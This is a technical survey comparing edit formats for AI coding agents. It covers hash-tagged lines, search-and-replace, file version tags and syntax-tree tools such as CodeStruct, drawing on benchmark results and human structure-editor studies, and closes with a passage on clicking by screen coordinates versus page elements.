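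The patch format did worst for nearly every model. Hash-tagged lines matched or beat search-and-replace for most models, and the weakest models gained the most. Grok Code Fast 1 completed 6.7% of tasks with patches and 68.3% with tags. Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3% with tags, 5 points above its score with search-and-replace.

The first of these gains is weak evidence about the tags themselves. OpenAI's models have trained on the patch format and Grok hasn't, so much of the rise probably came from dropping an unfamiliar format, and search-and-replace might have achieved a good part of it. The 5-point gain is the fairer comparison. With 540 attempts for each format, it is about twice the standard error if the attempts are independent, so it could be real but is uncertain. Bölük also wrote the winning tool.

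The post mixes success rates with failure rates. The 6.7% and 68.3% are shares of tasks passed, and oh-my-pi's README also presents them as an improvement. The 50.7% for Grok 4 and 46.2% for GLM-4.7 are failure rates with the patch format.

nwyin, in *Hashline vs Replace*, set out to verify the result before adopting tags in another coding agent, and found no clear winner. The test used three models and 20 tasks in each of three programming languages, with one attempt per task. In each cell below, the first figure is for search-and-replace and the second for hash-tagged lines.

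| Model | Python | TypeScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% / 70% | 80% / 85% | 95% / 90% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90% / 85% | 85% / 85% | 85% / 90% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65% / 50% | 75% / 70% | 45% / 55% |

Models solved 143 of the 180 tasks with search-and-replace and 136 with tags. The whole difference came from the Python tasks. nwyin suggests that edits by line go wrong more easily in Python because indentation is part of the language's syntax. But one task is worth 5 points in this table, the scores for tags came from earlier runs, and nwyin warns that the samples are small.

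According to nwyin, the test also differed from Bölük's benchmark by not letting models see reports from a language server, a program that points out errors such as mismatched types. A model that sees such a report can try again, which may help some formats more than others.

nwyin also looked at why 20 search-and-replace edits failed. In about eleven, the model had quoted code that wasn't in the file at all. In about eight, it had copied the displayed line numbers into the quotation, and in one there was a stray space at the end of a line. This fits poorly with Bölük's complaint that models know what to change but trip over exact spacing. It also points to something a tag gives up. A model that misremembers the old code can't quote it, so its edit fails cleanly. With tags, the same model only has to copy a few characters, and its edit goes through. Bölük argues that a model able to recall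 an arbitrary tag probably knows what it is editing, but copying a tag is weaker evidence of that than reproducing the line.

For the strongest models, the edit format may hardly affect success. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on 45 tasks, with and without the file-editing tools. Without them, the model had to edit through shell commands, but the number of tasks it passed differed by at most one from the normal runs. The study didn't test hash-tagged lines, but its result suggests they would have had little room to improve the score.

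### Whether tags stop stale edits

Neither benchmark tested the separate claim that tags prevent stale edits, because neither had a colleague or second agent changing files while the model worked. Later accounts have confused the two claims. *Hashed Edit*, a set of instructions for coding agents, reports that tags cut "stale-line edit failures" from about 93% to 32% on Grok Code. Those figures appear to be Bölük's 6.7% and 68.3% subtracted from 100, which would make them the shares of bug-fixing tasks that the model failed for any reason.

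The argument that tags stop stale edits is based on their design and on arithmetic, and it is strong for lines with distinctive text. Tags at both ends of a line range should turn nearly all the silent errors that Althoubi found with shifted ranges into refusals. After a refusal, the agent still has to read the file again and resend the edit before the change is made.

Tags also catch some of the model's own mistakes. The harness rejects an edit meant for line 52 if the model writes 51 with line 52's tag, but accepts it if the model copies both the number and the tag from the wrong line.

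### Tags that follow their lines

When a colleague adds an import at the top of a file, every numbered tag below it fails, even though the code on those lines hasn't changed. Some later tools avoid refusing these edits by leaving the line number out of the tag. *pi-hashline-edit-pro* has 262,144 possible tags and assigns a different one when two lines would get the same tag, so each tag identifies a single line.

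rianico (2026), in *pi-better-edit*, goes further and keeps track of each line as the file changes. The harness stores the version that the model read. When an edit arrives, it aligns that version with the current file to find where each line has gone. If someone has added two lines above the target or re-indented the whole file, the edit still applies. If someone has changed the target's wording, even by a semicolon, the harness refuses and returns the current lines with fresh tags. It also refuses when another session has changed lines inside the range, which closes the gap left by checking only the ends.

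Whether such an edit is safe depends on how the old version of the file is aligned with the new one. When lines repeat, there may be several ways to match the two versions, and rianico's tool breaks ties by choosing the match that moves lines the least. This is a sensible guess, but it could pick the wrong line.

### One tag for the whole file

Bölük's own project went the other way. By version 15.5.13 of oh-my-pi, each file has one tag of four characters, computed from its complete text, and edits use plain line numbers. The timeout edit would look like this:

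```
¶client.py#7C1E
replace 10..10:
+    timeout = 60
```

The harness accepts the line numbers only if the whole file still matches the tag, apart from trivial differences such as trailing spaces. This check catches the repeated timeout and the rewritten line 45. It also catches the deletion of `@require_login` just above the function, which search-and-replace does not.

Processors, databases and websites have long used the same idea. The processor instruction compare-and-swap writes a new value to memory only if the memory still holds the expected value. Many databases keep a version number with each record, and a program can ask to update customer 7 only if the record is still at version 12. On the web, a server can send a page with a version label called an ETag. A client that later wants to replace the page sends the label back, and the server refuses if the page has changed since. *pi-hashline*,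 another tool with one tag per file, calls its check "optimistic-concurrency", the database term for letting everyone work without locks and checking for conflicts when writing.

Compare-and-swap compares and writes in one indivisible step. A harness that hashes a file and then writes to it leaves a brief gap in which a colleague could save the file undetected. Locking the file closes the gap only if the colleague's editor respects the lock.

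The model doesn't need to handle the tag. In *Orchestral AI* (2026), a framework for building agents, the harness stores the hash of each file the model has read. It rejects edits to files the model hasn't read, a check that OpenCode describes to its model but doesn't perform. If a file has changed since the model read it, the harness returns an error with the times of the read and the change, and an instruction to read the file again. The model still identifies its target by quoting text, so the version check is used in addition to the content anchor.

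Checking the whole file leads to more refusals, since even fixing a typo in a distant comment invalidates the tag. According to the documentation of oh-my-pi's *edit* tool, the harness keeps the version the model saw and tries to merge an edit with an outdated tag into the current file, without fuzzy matching of context. If it can't establish that the result is valid, it refuses the edit and shows the current lines around the target.

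A file tag also gives no protection against a wrong line number. If the model writes 14 instead of 10, and nobody has touched the file, the tag matches and the edit changes the wrong timeout. oh-my-pi's release notes describe a common form of this error, in which a range stops one line too early or too late and leaves a closing bracket duplicated or missing. The harness now repairs such an edit when a single correction at the edge of the range balances the brackets exactly. Python functions don't end in a bracket, so the repair helps little with them.

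The table compares the three designs on an edit to the function in `reports.py`.

| Event before the edit lands | Line number and tag at each end | One tag for the file | Tags that follow lines (rianico) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague adds a line above the function | Refused | Merged or refused | Applied correctly |
| A colleague rewrites a line inside it | Colleague's change lost | Refused | Refused |
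| A colleague changes code below it | Applied correctly | Merged or refused | Applied correctly |
| The model gets a line number wrong | Usually refused | Wrong lines changed | No numbers to get wrong |

All three designs check the file that the agent is about to change, but an agent often bases an edit on several sources. *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (2026) gives an example in which someone renames a function and updates the code that calls it. A query made while the search index is still refreshing returns the caller's new text with the index's old record of which function it calls. Each part is valid for some version of the code, but no version contained both. A tag on the caller's file would match, because that text is current. To catch the mismatch, every tool would have to report which version of the whole code base its answer came from,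 and the harness would have to compare those versions.

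## What structure editors taught about the errors of human programmers

The commands described so far treat a file as lines of text. A structure editor works on units of code, such as functions, conditions and expressions, and has no command that produces malformed code. Programmers have used such editors since the early 1980s, and studies of their mistakes show how ruling out broken syntax affects the errors they make.

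### Editing a tree

A syntax tree represents a program as nested parts called nodes. A function contains statements, for example, and a conditional contains a test and the statements that depend on it. In a structure editor, the user changes the tree with commands such as insert, delete and wrap, and the editor displays the result. Every command turns one well-formed tree into another, so the user can't leave a bracket open or write half an `if`.

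Suppose the shortened function in `reports.py` should delete a report only if the report isn't locked. In text, the finished edit looks like this:

```
def delete_report(report_id):
    report = find(report_id)
    if not report.locked:
        report.delete()
    return True
```

The programmer types the `if` line and then indents the line below it. Between those two steps, the file isn't valid Python. In a structure editor, the programmer selects the node `report.delete()` and chooses "wrap in if", which gives this tree:

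```
function delete_report
├─ report = find(report_id)
├─ if
│  ├─ condition: [true or false]
│  └─ body: report.delete()
└─ return True
```

The entry in square brackets is a typed hole, a placeholder that marks a missing part and records what type of value belongs there. Filling it with `not report.locked` completes the edit. The tree is well-formed throughout, but the programmer can still select the wrong part of it. If the selection also includes `return True`, both statements end up inside the condition, and the program is still valid but no longer returns `True` for a locked report.

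*Editing Code*, a university lecture (LaToza, 2019), credits the Cornell Program Synthesizer of 1981 with introducing the key concepts. Among the later systems that built on them, Scratch, a language for teaching children, shows the nodes as blocks that snap together. JetBrains MPS is a projectional editor, which stores the tree and draws, or projects, the familiar text from it. Each node has a unique identifier, and each use of a variable points to the identifier of its definition, so renaming the variable updates every use.

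Hazel, a research language and editor, extends the idea from syntax to types. *Totally Live Programming with Hazel* (Omar, Blinn and Moon, 2024) describes a "gap problem" in which ordinary language definitions give no meaning to an unfinished program such as `2 +`, so the tools that analyse code stop working until the programmer finishes it. Hazel puts a hole after the plus sign. If the programmer enters `true` there, where a number belongs, Hazel keeps `true` inside a hole that marks the mismatch and continues analysing the rest of the program.

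*Hazelnut* (2016) defines a small mathematical model of such an editor and gives a computer-checked proof that no edit action leaves the program without a meaning. If a program e has a type τ and an edit action turns e into e′, then e′ also has some type τ′. Either program may contain holes. The result covers every intermediate state as well as the finished program, but it doesn't cover the programmer's intention, so both versions of the locked-report edit would satisfy it.

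### Errors that become rarer

The most detailed study of mistakes in a projectional editor is *Efficiency of Projectional Editing* (Berger, Völter and colleagues, 2016). The study randomly assigned 14 graduate students to edit C code either in MPS, after a 45-minute tutorial, or in Eclipse, a conventional text-based environment. Five professional developers who already used MPS did the same tasks later. The participants corrected logical expressions, entered a sorting algorithm, wrote function headers and reorganised existing code. The table gives the average number of errors per person when correcting the expressions.

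| Error | Students, text (6) | Students, MPS (8) | Professionals, MPS (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing mistake | 6.5 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Input left in place although the editor marked it invalid | 0 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Deleted more than intended | 0 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Valid edit with the wrong result | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Typing mistakes fell by about 40% among the students who used MPS, and by a similar amount when students entered the sorting algorithm. But the same students made nearly twice as many errors overall as those using text. The professionals made the fewest errors, but they had also programmed for longer, so practice with MPS may not be the only reason.

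A later study, *Pantograph* (Prinz, Blanchette and Lampropoulos, 2024), found a sharper fall in syntax errors. Its 13 participants worked on six programming tasks in a text editor and six in Pantograph, a structure editor that keeps programs well-typed. Twelve participants made a syntax error in text, but only three entered invalid syntax in Pantograph. The three don't include participants whose only invalid entries were attempts to enter several program parts at once, which Pantograph doesn't allow. Participants made type errors in 24 of the tasks they attempted in text, and tried to enter something of the wrong type in 14 of those they attempted in Pantograph.

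Structured editing seems to help most when people don't know the syntax. Hollmann (2017), in *What's the Effect of Projectional Editors for Creating Words For Unknown Languages?*, found that people writing in an unfamiliar language were far more productive with a projectional editor than with plain text. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2022) taught 26 students aged 12 to 16 who were moving from Scratch's blocks to Python. Those who first used an intermediate editor with some structural support finished tasks about twice as fast as those who went straight to Python, and asked for help less than a quarter as often. The study tested a route from blocks to text, so it doesn't show that experienced programmers make fewer errors with blocks.

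Structure editors save programmers time correcting these errors, but preventing them improves safety less than one might expect from their number, because most would never have reached a running program. When a bracket is unbalanced, for example, the compiler rejects the program and usually reports a location near the mistake.

### Valid edits to the wrong node

The last row of the table is more worrying. One participant in Berger and colleagues' experiment had to turn `p && q` ("p and q") into `!(p && q)` ("not both"). She typed an exclamation mark in front of `p`, which negated `p` alone, and then added parentheses around the result, which gave her `(!p && q)`. This expression is valid, so the editor had no reason to flag it. But if `p` and `q` are both false, the expression she wanted is true and the one she wrote is false.

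Students made 2.5 such errors each in MPS and 0.2 in text, partly because that version of MPS didn't support adding parentheses across different parts of the tree. When students entered the sorting algorithm in MPS, they made only about 0.1 each. Still, the professionals made 1.6 each on the expressions, a third of all their errors there. Compared with the students using MPS, the professionals made about 60% fewer typing mistakes but only about 35% fewer valid edits with the wrong result. These percentages are rough because one group had five people and the other had eight.

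Users often had difficulty selecting code because things that look adjacent on the screen may be far apart in the tree. One student wanted to select `1+2` in `1+2+3`, but the tree grouped the 2 with the 3, so the editor selected `2+3`. Some participants in the Pantograph study were also unsure what to select. On 15 occasions in Pantograph, compared with 6 in the text editor, they made several trial selections before deciding what to do.

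References between nodes caused another kind of silent error. When students using MPS cut code from one function and pasted it into another, its variables temporarily lost their links to their definitions, and one student reported that some then linked to the wrong objects. MPS has a separate command for moving a node, which can look equivalent to cutting and pasting on the screen but keeps the links intact. The professionals used the move command in 60% of the reorganising tasks, and the students using MPS used it in 35%.

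In Pantograph, an edit to the right node can have unwanted effects elsewhere, because the editor adjusts other code to keep the program well-typed. For example, if a programmer adds a parameter to a function, Pantograph adds a hole for the new value at every call. Almost all of the 13 study participants made good use of this in the tasks designed for it. But seven also changed a variable's type by accident while editing one of its arguments, even though the task had specified the type. The program remained valid because the editor had carried the mistake through to the definition.

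Programmers usually noticed when they had deleted too much. Berger and colleagues counted a deletion as excessive when the participant immediately retyped the missing code, so their figure consists almost entirely of errors that people caught and provides little evidence about deletions that nobody noticed.

### Why restructuring is laborious

Structure editors have a reputation for being hard to use, mostly because they make existing code hard to change. Researchers call this resistance to change viscosity. In text, a programmer can turn `(x * 2) + 1` into `(x + 1) * 2` by cutting one piece and pasting it somewhere else. Prinz and colleagues count six moves for the same change in Scratch, where the programmer has to take the expression apart and put it back together. Most structure editors don't let programmers select the piece that the text user cuts, such as `* 2`, because it isn't a complete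 node.

Pantograph adds a way to select such pieces: the user can select a node without one of the nodes inside it, which leaves a gap. When the user pastes the piece around another expression, that expression fills the gap. The change above then takes one cut and one paste. Swapping two expressions is still awkward, and on average participants took 1.4 times as long in Pantograph as in text. They had an hour's tutorial in Pantograph but years of practice with text.

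The time penalty in MPS depended on the task. Students took an average of 322 seconds to correct the expressions in MPS and 162 in Eclipse, but they took about the same time in both to enter the sorting algorithm (228 and 224 seconds). Berger and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any task and concluded that a short tutorial was enough to reach comparable speed. That conclusion is too strong for the expressions, because groups of eight and six people could easily be too small to show a real difference. It also fits poorly with their earlier survey, in which 21 professional MPS users were especially negative about editing expressions. Developers who built tools with MPS report in *Composable Languages for Bioinformatics* (2013) that most users need a few weeks of practice, and that going back to a text editor afterwards can also be frustrating.

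Programmers seem to need the freedom of text mainly while an edit is in progress. *Design requirements for more flexible structured editors* (Ko, Aung and Myers, 2005) found that a small set of patterns accounted for how Java programmers edited text. About two-thirds of the edits concerned names and lists, and most edits preserved the program's structure apart from briefly missing delimiters. Similarly, in recordings from the Pantograph study, 19 of the 20 edits that participants made by selecting text amounted to a change that a structure editor could express, seven of them only after a small follow-up edit.

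The tylr editors try to allow this temporary disorder. They let the user take the tree apart while editing, and they insert placeholders for whatever is missing so that the pieces always fit back together. In *tylr, a tiny tile-based structure editor*, Moon, Blinn and Omar (2022) compared the first version with a text editor and an editor built with MPS. Participants completed some modification tasks significantly faster with tylr than with the MPS-based editor, but were generally slower than with text. The same team reported in *Gradual Structure Editing with Obligations* (2023) that the next version was competitive with text on most tasks.

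Placeholders also avoid some silent guesses. If a programmer writes `p1 p2` where the language requires a symbol between the two names, a conventional parser may insert a comma without reporting it. The version of tylr described in *Syntactic Completions with Material Obligations* (Moon, Blinn and colleagues, 2025) shows a hole that stands for any symbol the grammar would allow there. A participant in the pilot study liked being able to "instantly see what it is that you're assuming I meant".

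Seven of the nine participants in the main study agreed the placeholders helped when writing code, but five felt they got in the way when changing it. At least five tried to delete a placeholder directly, which the editor doesn't allow. All nine came from social networks where people were already interested in such tools, so other programmers might be less patient.

### Text for people and structure for tools

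A hybrid editor lets people type ordinary text and gives the tree only to the tools that need it. In *Structures for Tools, Text for Users*, Beckmann, Thiede and colleagues (2026) built a version in which other software can attach a tool to part of a program, such as a display that shows the latest value of an expression. The display has to stay with its expression while the programmer edits the text around it.

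After each change, the system parses the text and compares the new tree with the old one. It then works out the steps that would turn the old tree into the new one, such as detaching a node from one parent and attaching it to another. If the programmer types `+ 3` after the number 2, the 2 becomes part of an addition, but the system still treats it as the same node, so a tool attached to the 2 moves with it. The comparison relies on heuristics and can in principle match the wrong nodes, much as rianico's line tracking can when lines repeat.

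Each tool can also set conditions that the tree must meet. Suppose the programmer types a quotation mark inside an expression that has a display attached, so that the file no longer parses. The text on the screen changes, but the system keeps the last valid tree and holds the change as pending. If the programmer types the closing quotation mark and the conditions hold again, the system accepts all the pending changes together. Otherwise, the programmer can either return to the last valid state or force the changes through, which may remove the display. Cutting and pasting the whole expression also works, because the tools never receive the intermediate state in which it is missing.

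Tools can change the program as well, through four commands that insert, delete, replace or wrap a node. The system translates each command into text and adds any punctuation it needs. Take this program:

```
a = 2 + 3
a * 4
```

If a tool replaces the `a` in the second line with its value, simple text substitution gives `2 + 3 * 4`, which is 14 instead of 20. The hybrid system first inserts `2 + 3` without parentheses, parses the result, and looks for a single node covering exactly the inserted text. It finds none, because the 3 now belongs to the multiplication, so it tries again with parentheses. An ordinary syntax check would miss this error because `2 + 3 * 4` is valid code.

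Beckmann and colleagues demonstrate the system with several working tools but haven't run a formal user study. In their own use, they found the notice about pending changes obtrusive. The system also couldn't detect when a user who deleted a stretch of text meant to delete the attached tool too.

### What carries over to a program that writes edits

A language model that edits a tree doesn't move a cursor, pick from a completion menu or get tired of typing. The slower times in Pantograph and MPS are therefore weak evidence of how long an agent would take. The weeks of practice people needed don't carry over directly to models either, although a model's familiarity with an edit format also matters. People who didn't know a language's syntax gained a lot from structure editors, but models would probably see that benefit only in rare languages, since current models handle the syntax of common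 ones well.

An agent also doesn't need to pass through broken intermediate states as a typist does. It can send a rewritten function in one command, and the harness can parse the result before saving it. This should remove much of the viscosity that people complained about, though it could return for changes that span several commands. The students using MPS couldn't write a function header until they had defined the types it mentioned, and a harness that required a complete and valid program after every command would impose the same order on an agent. Commands refused for this reason would be clean failures, and the harness could avoid many of them by holding changes as pending, as the hybrid editor does.

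Agents can also select the wrong node, because that error doesn't depend on hands or eyes. An agent asked to make deletion conditional can wrap two statements instead of one, or negate `p` when it should negate `p && q`. Agents can make accidental type changes like those in Pantograph too, because any command that updates other parts of the program to match an edit can spread a mistake well beyond the node the agent named. A harness could limit this by listing every place a command changed, so that the agent or a reviewer can notice unexpected effects.

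Tree commands also remove a warning that text edits sometimes give. A line range that ends one line too early may leave a bracket unclosed, and a parser will then reject the file. A tree command aimed at the wrong node always leaves a file that parses, so a successful parse is no evidence that the agent chose the right target. But a tree command can't cut a statement in half, and a function has far fewer nodes than possible ranges of characters, so there are fewer wrong targets. We can't tell from the human studies which effect is larger for a model, because many of the wrong selections came from cursor positions and unfamiliar shortcuts. The studies do suggest that a harness should ask for some evidence of the target besides its place in the tree, such as a quotation of the statement the agent means to wrap.

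## Agents that edit syntax trees

Kim and colleagues at Amazon published CodeStruct in April 2026. It lets agents edit functions, methods and classes by name while the files stay ordinary text.

### From a name to an edited file

CodeStruct has two tools. The reading tool, `readCode`, returns short files in full. For a file longer than about 10,000 characters, it returns a summary of the functions and classes. If the agent gives a name, the tool returns the full code of everything that matches.

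The editing tool, `editCode`, can insert, replace or remove code. To raise the download timeout in `client.py`, an agent would name `client.py::fetch`, choose "replace" and send the new function:

```
def fetch(url):
    retries = 3
    timeout = 60
    return get(url, retries, timeout)
```

The tool then proceeds as follows.

1. Parse the file into a syntax tree, or reuse a tree from an earlier call.
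2. Look for a node with the given name. If there is none, return "Selector not found".
3. Indent the new code to match the old.
4. Insert the new code after the node, replace the node with it, or remove the node.
5. Check the new tree, and return "Invalid syntax" if it contains an error.
6. Write the file.

An edit that replaces a function by name doesn't depend on line numbers, but the agent has to rewrite the whole function to change one number, and the tool doesn't check whether the function's body has changed. If a colleague raises `retries` from 3 to 5 after the agent reads the function, the agent's edit sets it back to 3 without an error. A harness could prevent this by hashing the function when the agent reads it and rejecting the edit if the hash has changed.

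Reusing an earlier tree adds a similar risk for the rest of the file. Kim and colleagues don't say how the tool detects that the file has changed since it built the tree.

Amazon's coding product Kiro uses the same kind of names and adds a command, `replace_in_node`, for edits smaller than a function. In Amazon's own test on 50 tasks, the structured tools cut the average number of model calls from 41 to 27, but Amazon doesn't report whether the agent solved more tasks.

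### Results on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and an agent solves an issue if its patch passes that issue's tests. Kim and colleagues ran SWE-agent on it with six models, first with its usual text tools and then with CodeStruct. The prompts and budgets stayed the same, and the text version also had a map of each repository's functions. Failed-edit counts are averages per task.

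| Model | Solved, text | Solved, CodeStruct | Failed edits, text | Failed edits, CodeStruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 67.2% | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.4% | 62.0% | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 61.2% | 66.2% | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5-nano | 19.6% | 40.4% | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.8% | 16.0% | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 13.0% | 14.2 | 12.0 |

GPT-5-nano solved 104 more tasks with CodeStruct and Qwen3-Coder solved 25 more, and these gains are probably real. GPT-5-mini gained eight tasks and GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B gained six each, which could easily be chance, since results on individual tasks change a lot in both directions. When Kim and colleagues took the reading tool away from GPT-5-mini, it failed 54 tasks it had solved before but solved 28 it had failed.

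A second benchmark, CodeAssistBench, has 135 programming-assistance tasks in seven languages. All six models did better with CodeStruct, but four of them improved by only one task. Qwen3-32B improved the most, by six tasks.

For some models, CodeStruct's cost savings are clearer than its gains in accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified, it cut the cost of running GPT-5 by about a fifth and GPT-5-mini by about a third. It raised GPT-5-nano's cost by 41% because that model kept working on tasks it had previously abandoned.

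All six models are now well behind the best. *The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that the top agents scored above 70% on SWE-bench by late 2025, and *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) cites a 2026 statement by OpenAI that SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding ability. The interface comparison is still informative for these six models, but newer ones may have less to gain.

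### Fewer failed edits and more wrong patches

Failed edits fell by 76 to 88% for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-Coder. Kim and colleagues counted them by searching the agents' logs for error messages from the editing tools, so an edit that replaced the wrong function without causing an error would count as a success. The drop means these models wasted fewer attempts, but it isn't evidence that they misplaced fewer edits.

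It is also unclear why the text edits failed. Kim and colleagues blame quotations that match nowhere or in several places, but they report that the logs contained no error message for either problem.

With CodeStruct, GPT-5-nano solved twice as many tasks as it had with text tools, but its failed edits rose by 20%, from 459 to 551. It had ended 233 of the 500 tasks with an empty patch when using text tools, usually after repeated invalid edits or looping, compared with 36 when using CodeStruct. Kim and colleagues explain that the model found the right code more often and so attempted more edits, but had trouble writing the commands correctly. They don't report how many edits it attempted, so its failure rate per edit may have fallen.

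They report empty-patch figures for three models, so readers can also work out how many of those models' patches were wrong.

| Model and tools | Empty patch | Patch failed the tests | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, text | 35 | 163 | 302 |
| GPT-5-mini, CodeStruct | 6 | 184 | 310 |
| GPT-5-nano, text | 233 | 169 | 98 |
| GPT-5-nano, CodeStruct | 36 | 262 | 202 |
| Qwen3-8B, text | 179 | 255 | 66 |
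| Qwen3-8B, CodeStruct | 138 | 297 | 65 |

All three models submitted more wrong patches with CodeStruct. GPT-5-nano also solved many more tasks, and the share of its non-empty patches that passed rose from 37% to 44%. Qwen3-8B submitted 42 more wrong patches and solved one fewer task. Kim and colleagues conclude that its failures come from weak reasoning, which a better interface doesn't fix.

A developer can at least see that an empty patch fixes nothing. The benchmark's tests catch the wrong patches, but a developer who has just discovered a bug may not have a test for it yet. A weak model with an easier editing tool could therefore make more work for reviewers.

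### Removing one of the tools

Kim and colleagues also tested two models with only one of the structured tools, leaving text tools to do the other job.

| Tools | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 14.8% | 60.4% |
| Structured reading, text editing | 12.8% | 60.6% |
| Text reading, structured editing | 8.2% | 56.8% |
| Both structured | 16.0% | 62.0% |

Removing the reading tool hurt performance the most. Qwen3-32B failed 60 of the 80 tasks it had solved with both tools. On those 60, the share of runs that used up the model's context (the amount of text it can handle at once) rose from 15% to 75%. The model searched through whole files and called the text-editing tool nearly eight times as often. An agent needs to know a function's name before it can edit by name, and the reading tool had supplied those names.

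Without the editing tool, GPT-5-mini completed only seven fewer tasks, but its runs cost 39% more. Kim and colleagues attribute the higher cost to text edits, which took more attempts and more checking.

Neither tool alone clearly beat plain text tools. This may be partly because the mixed sets were awkward to use, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the model kept planning as if it still had the missing reading tool. They didn't run this test on GPT-5-nano, which had the largest gain in the study, so we don't know whether that gain came from reading or editing by name.

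### Two functions with the same name

A path such as `file.py::ClassName::method`, which Kim and colleagues describe as an unambiguous reference, can be ambiguous, depending on how much of it the agent gives and what else is in the file. In Althoubi's benchmark, duplicate names caused 12.7% of whole-function edits to go wrong without drift. Althoubi therefore groups function names with line numbers, since neither quotes any of the old code.

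Most such collisions probably come from methods, because classes in one file often have methods with the same name. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the agent edits `SQLDeleteCompiler.as_sql` in the web framework Django. Several classes in that file have an `as_sql` method, so the agent includes the class name to specify which one to edit.

A class name doesn't help when the duplicates are in the same class. Python programs often define one method to read a value and another with the same name to set it:

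```
class Client:
    @property
    def timeout(self):
        return self._timeout

    @timeout.setter
    def timeout(self, seconds):
        self._timeout = seconds
```

The path `client.py::Client::timeout` matches both methods. Suppose an agent sends a new version of the second one that rejects negative values. A tool that takes the first match would instead replace the method that reads the timeout, and the file would still parse.

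CodeStruct's reading tool handles duplicate names safely because it returns every match, so the agent can see there are several. It also accepts partial names, so `guf` finds `get_user_file`. Kim and colleagues' algorithm for the editing tool looks for a single node and has errors for a missing name and for invalid syntax, but none for a name that matches several nodes. They don't say which node it would choose, or whether it accepts partial names too. Accepting them would be much riskier in an edit, where a wrong match changes code instead of just displaying it.

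Serena, which lets agents edit code by name, refuses to replace anything when several functions or methods in the file match the name, according to Glama's *replace_symbol_body*, a page in a directory of agent tools. The error message lists the locations of the matches, but it also suggests replacing the code by line number, which would bypass this protection.

Another version of Serena's code on Glama lets the agent add an index, as in `Client/timeout[1]`, for languages such as Java where several methods can share a name. The index settles which method the agent means, but if it follows the order in the file, it will change when a colleague adds another version of the method above the target. This version also makes an exception to the refusal when a name such as `connect` fits both a standalone function and a method of a class. The tool takes the function, because `connect` is its full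 path, and doesn't warn an agent that meant the method.

A tool in docs.rs' *harn-hostlib 0.8.95*, a library of functions for coding agents, requires exactly one match by default and otherwise returns the text of every candidate. The agent can then compare the code itself, which is better evidence than a list of locations. The agent can also ask for the first match or all matches, but this brings back the risk of editing the wrong code.

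A different tool on docs.rs doesn't refuse when several functions share a name. The agent supplies a line number as a hint, and the tool picks the function of that name that starts closest to it. Suppose two such functions start at lines 20 and 30, and the agent wants the second. If a colleague adds eight lines at the top of the file, the functions move to lines 28 and 38. If the agent still supplies line 30, the tool picks the first function because it is now closer.

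### Valid code with the wrong meaning

The syntax check in `editCode` accepts any edit that leaves valid code, even if the edit changes the wrong function or has the wrong meaning. If an agent renames a variable `t` to `timeout` in a function that already has a `timeout`, the two variables become one, and the code still parses. In *Multi-Agent Coordinated Rename Refactoring* (2026), agents make renames through a programming environment's rename tool, which checks for name clashes before changing anything.

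A check like that covers only the known hazards of a particular operation. *RefactorAssist* (2026) found that models often break working code when they reorganise it, and recommends running tests before accepting the result.

CodeStruct also needs the file to parse before the edit. Most committed code parses, but a file with an unresolved merge conflict doesn't, and an agent may well have to repair one. Tree tools also don't work on documentation or on file formats they have no parser for. For these, the harn-hostlib tool returns an error and suggests a text patch. An agent therefore still needs text tools and is subject to their matching rules when it uses them.

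### Changes that span several files

CodeStruct edits one file at a time. If an agent adds a required parameter to `fetch`, every file that calls `fetch(url)` still parses, but the calls fail when the program runs. *Beyond Text Editing* (Pulo, 2026) proposes commands that make a whole change at once, such as `AddParam`, which adds the parameter and updates every call.

Pulo tested the idea on one task, renaming a Java method across eight files with names chosen to defeat simple text replacement. Five of six models succeeded with the structured tool, using between 7,000 and 23,000 tokens each. Cursor, a commercial coding assistant, sometimes succeeded by editing text but usually needed hundreds of thousands of tokens. Pulo chose the names, built the tool and judged the results, so the test shows that the approach can work but not how often it would be better than editing text.

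Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, found the opposite. Agents that used text search to find the places to change completed every multi-file rename. Agents with a language server that returned only the locations of references failed three-quarters of the renames because they missed a call. Showing the text of each reference recovered most of the difference but not all, because the renames also had to change comments and strings, which a language server doesn't include among references.

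The two results are consistent if the names in the code matter as much as the tool. In a separate test, Xu asked agents to list every call to a function. In a web framework where many names also occurred in comments and unrelated code, only about half of the calls that agents reported from text search were real. In a project with distinctive names, all the calls they reported this way were real.

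Renaming by text search can change things that only look like the target, while a structured rename can miss mentions that matter. For example, if a program looks up `fetch` by a name stored in a string, a structured rename may leave the string unchanged, and the lookup will fail later. After the rename, the agent could search the text for the old name and check any remaining matches.

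## Clicking by screen coordinates or by page element

Agents that work in a browser or a desktop program use the same buttons and menus as people. An agent can name a button by its position on the screen or by its entry in a list of elements. Suppose someone asks an agent to check an invoice, and the page has two buttons:

```
[13] button "Pay now"           at (640, 252)
[14] button "Review details"    at (640, 312)
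```

A positional reference gives screen coordinates. When the agent sends `click(640, 312)`, the harness moves the pointer to that point and clicks whatever is underneath. A structured reference gives the number of a page element. When the agent sends `click [14]`, the harness finds that element and activates it.

### What each method needs from the application

To click by coordinates, the harness takes a screenshot, the model estimates a point on it, and the operating system delivers the click. This works in any program that people can operate with a mouse, including a remote desktop that reaches the harness only as a picture.

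The model and the harness have to agree on units. *Tactile* (2026), which describes a system for controlling Macs, uses one set of coordinates throughout because agents commonly mix up screenshot pixels, the finer pixels of a high-resolution display, and positions on the whole screen. If a display has two pixels per unit in each direction, the button at (640, 312) appears at (1280, 624) in a full-size screenshot. An agent that sends the larger numbers to a harness expecting the smaller ones will click far below and to the right of it. Web pages add another source of confusion. The web agent in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) measures points from the corner of the visible part of the page, so they differ from positions on the full page or in a resized screenshot.

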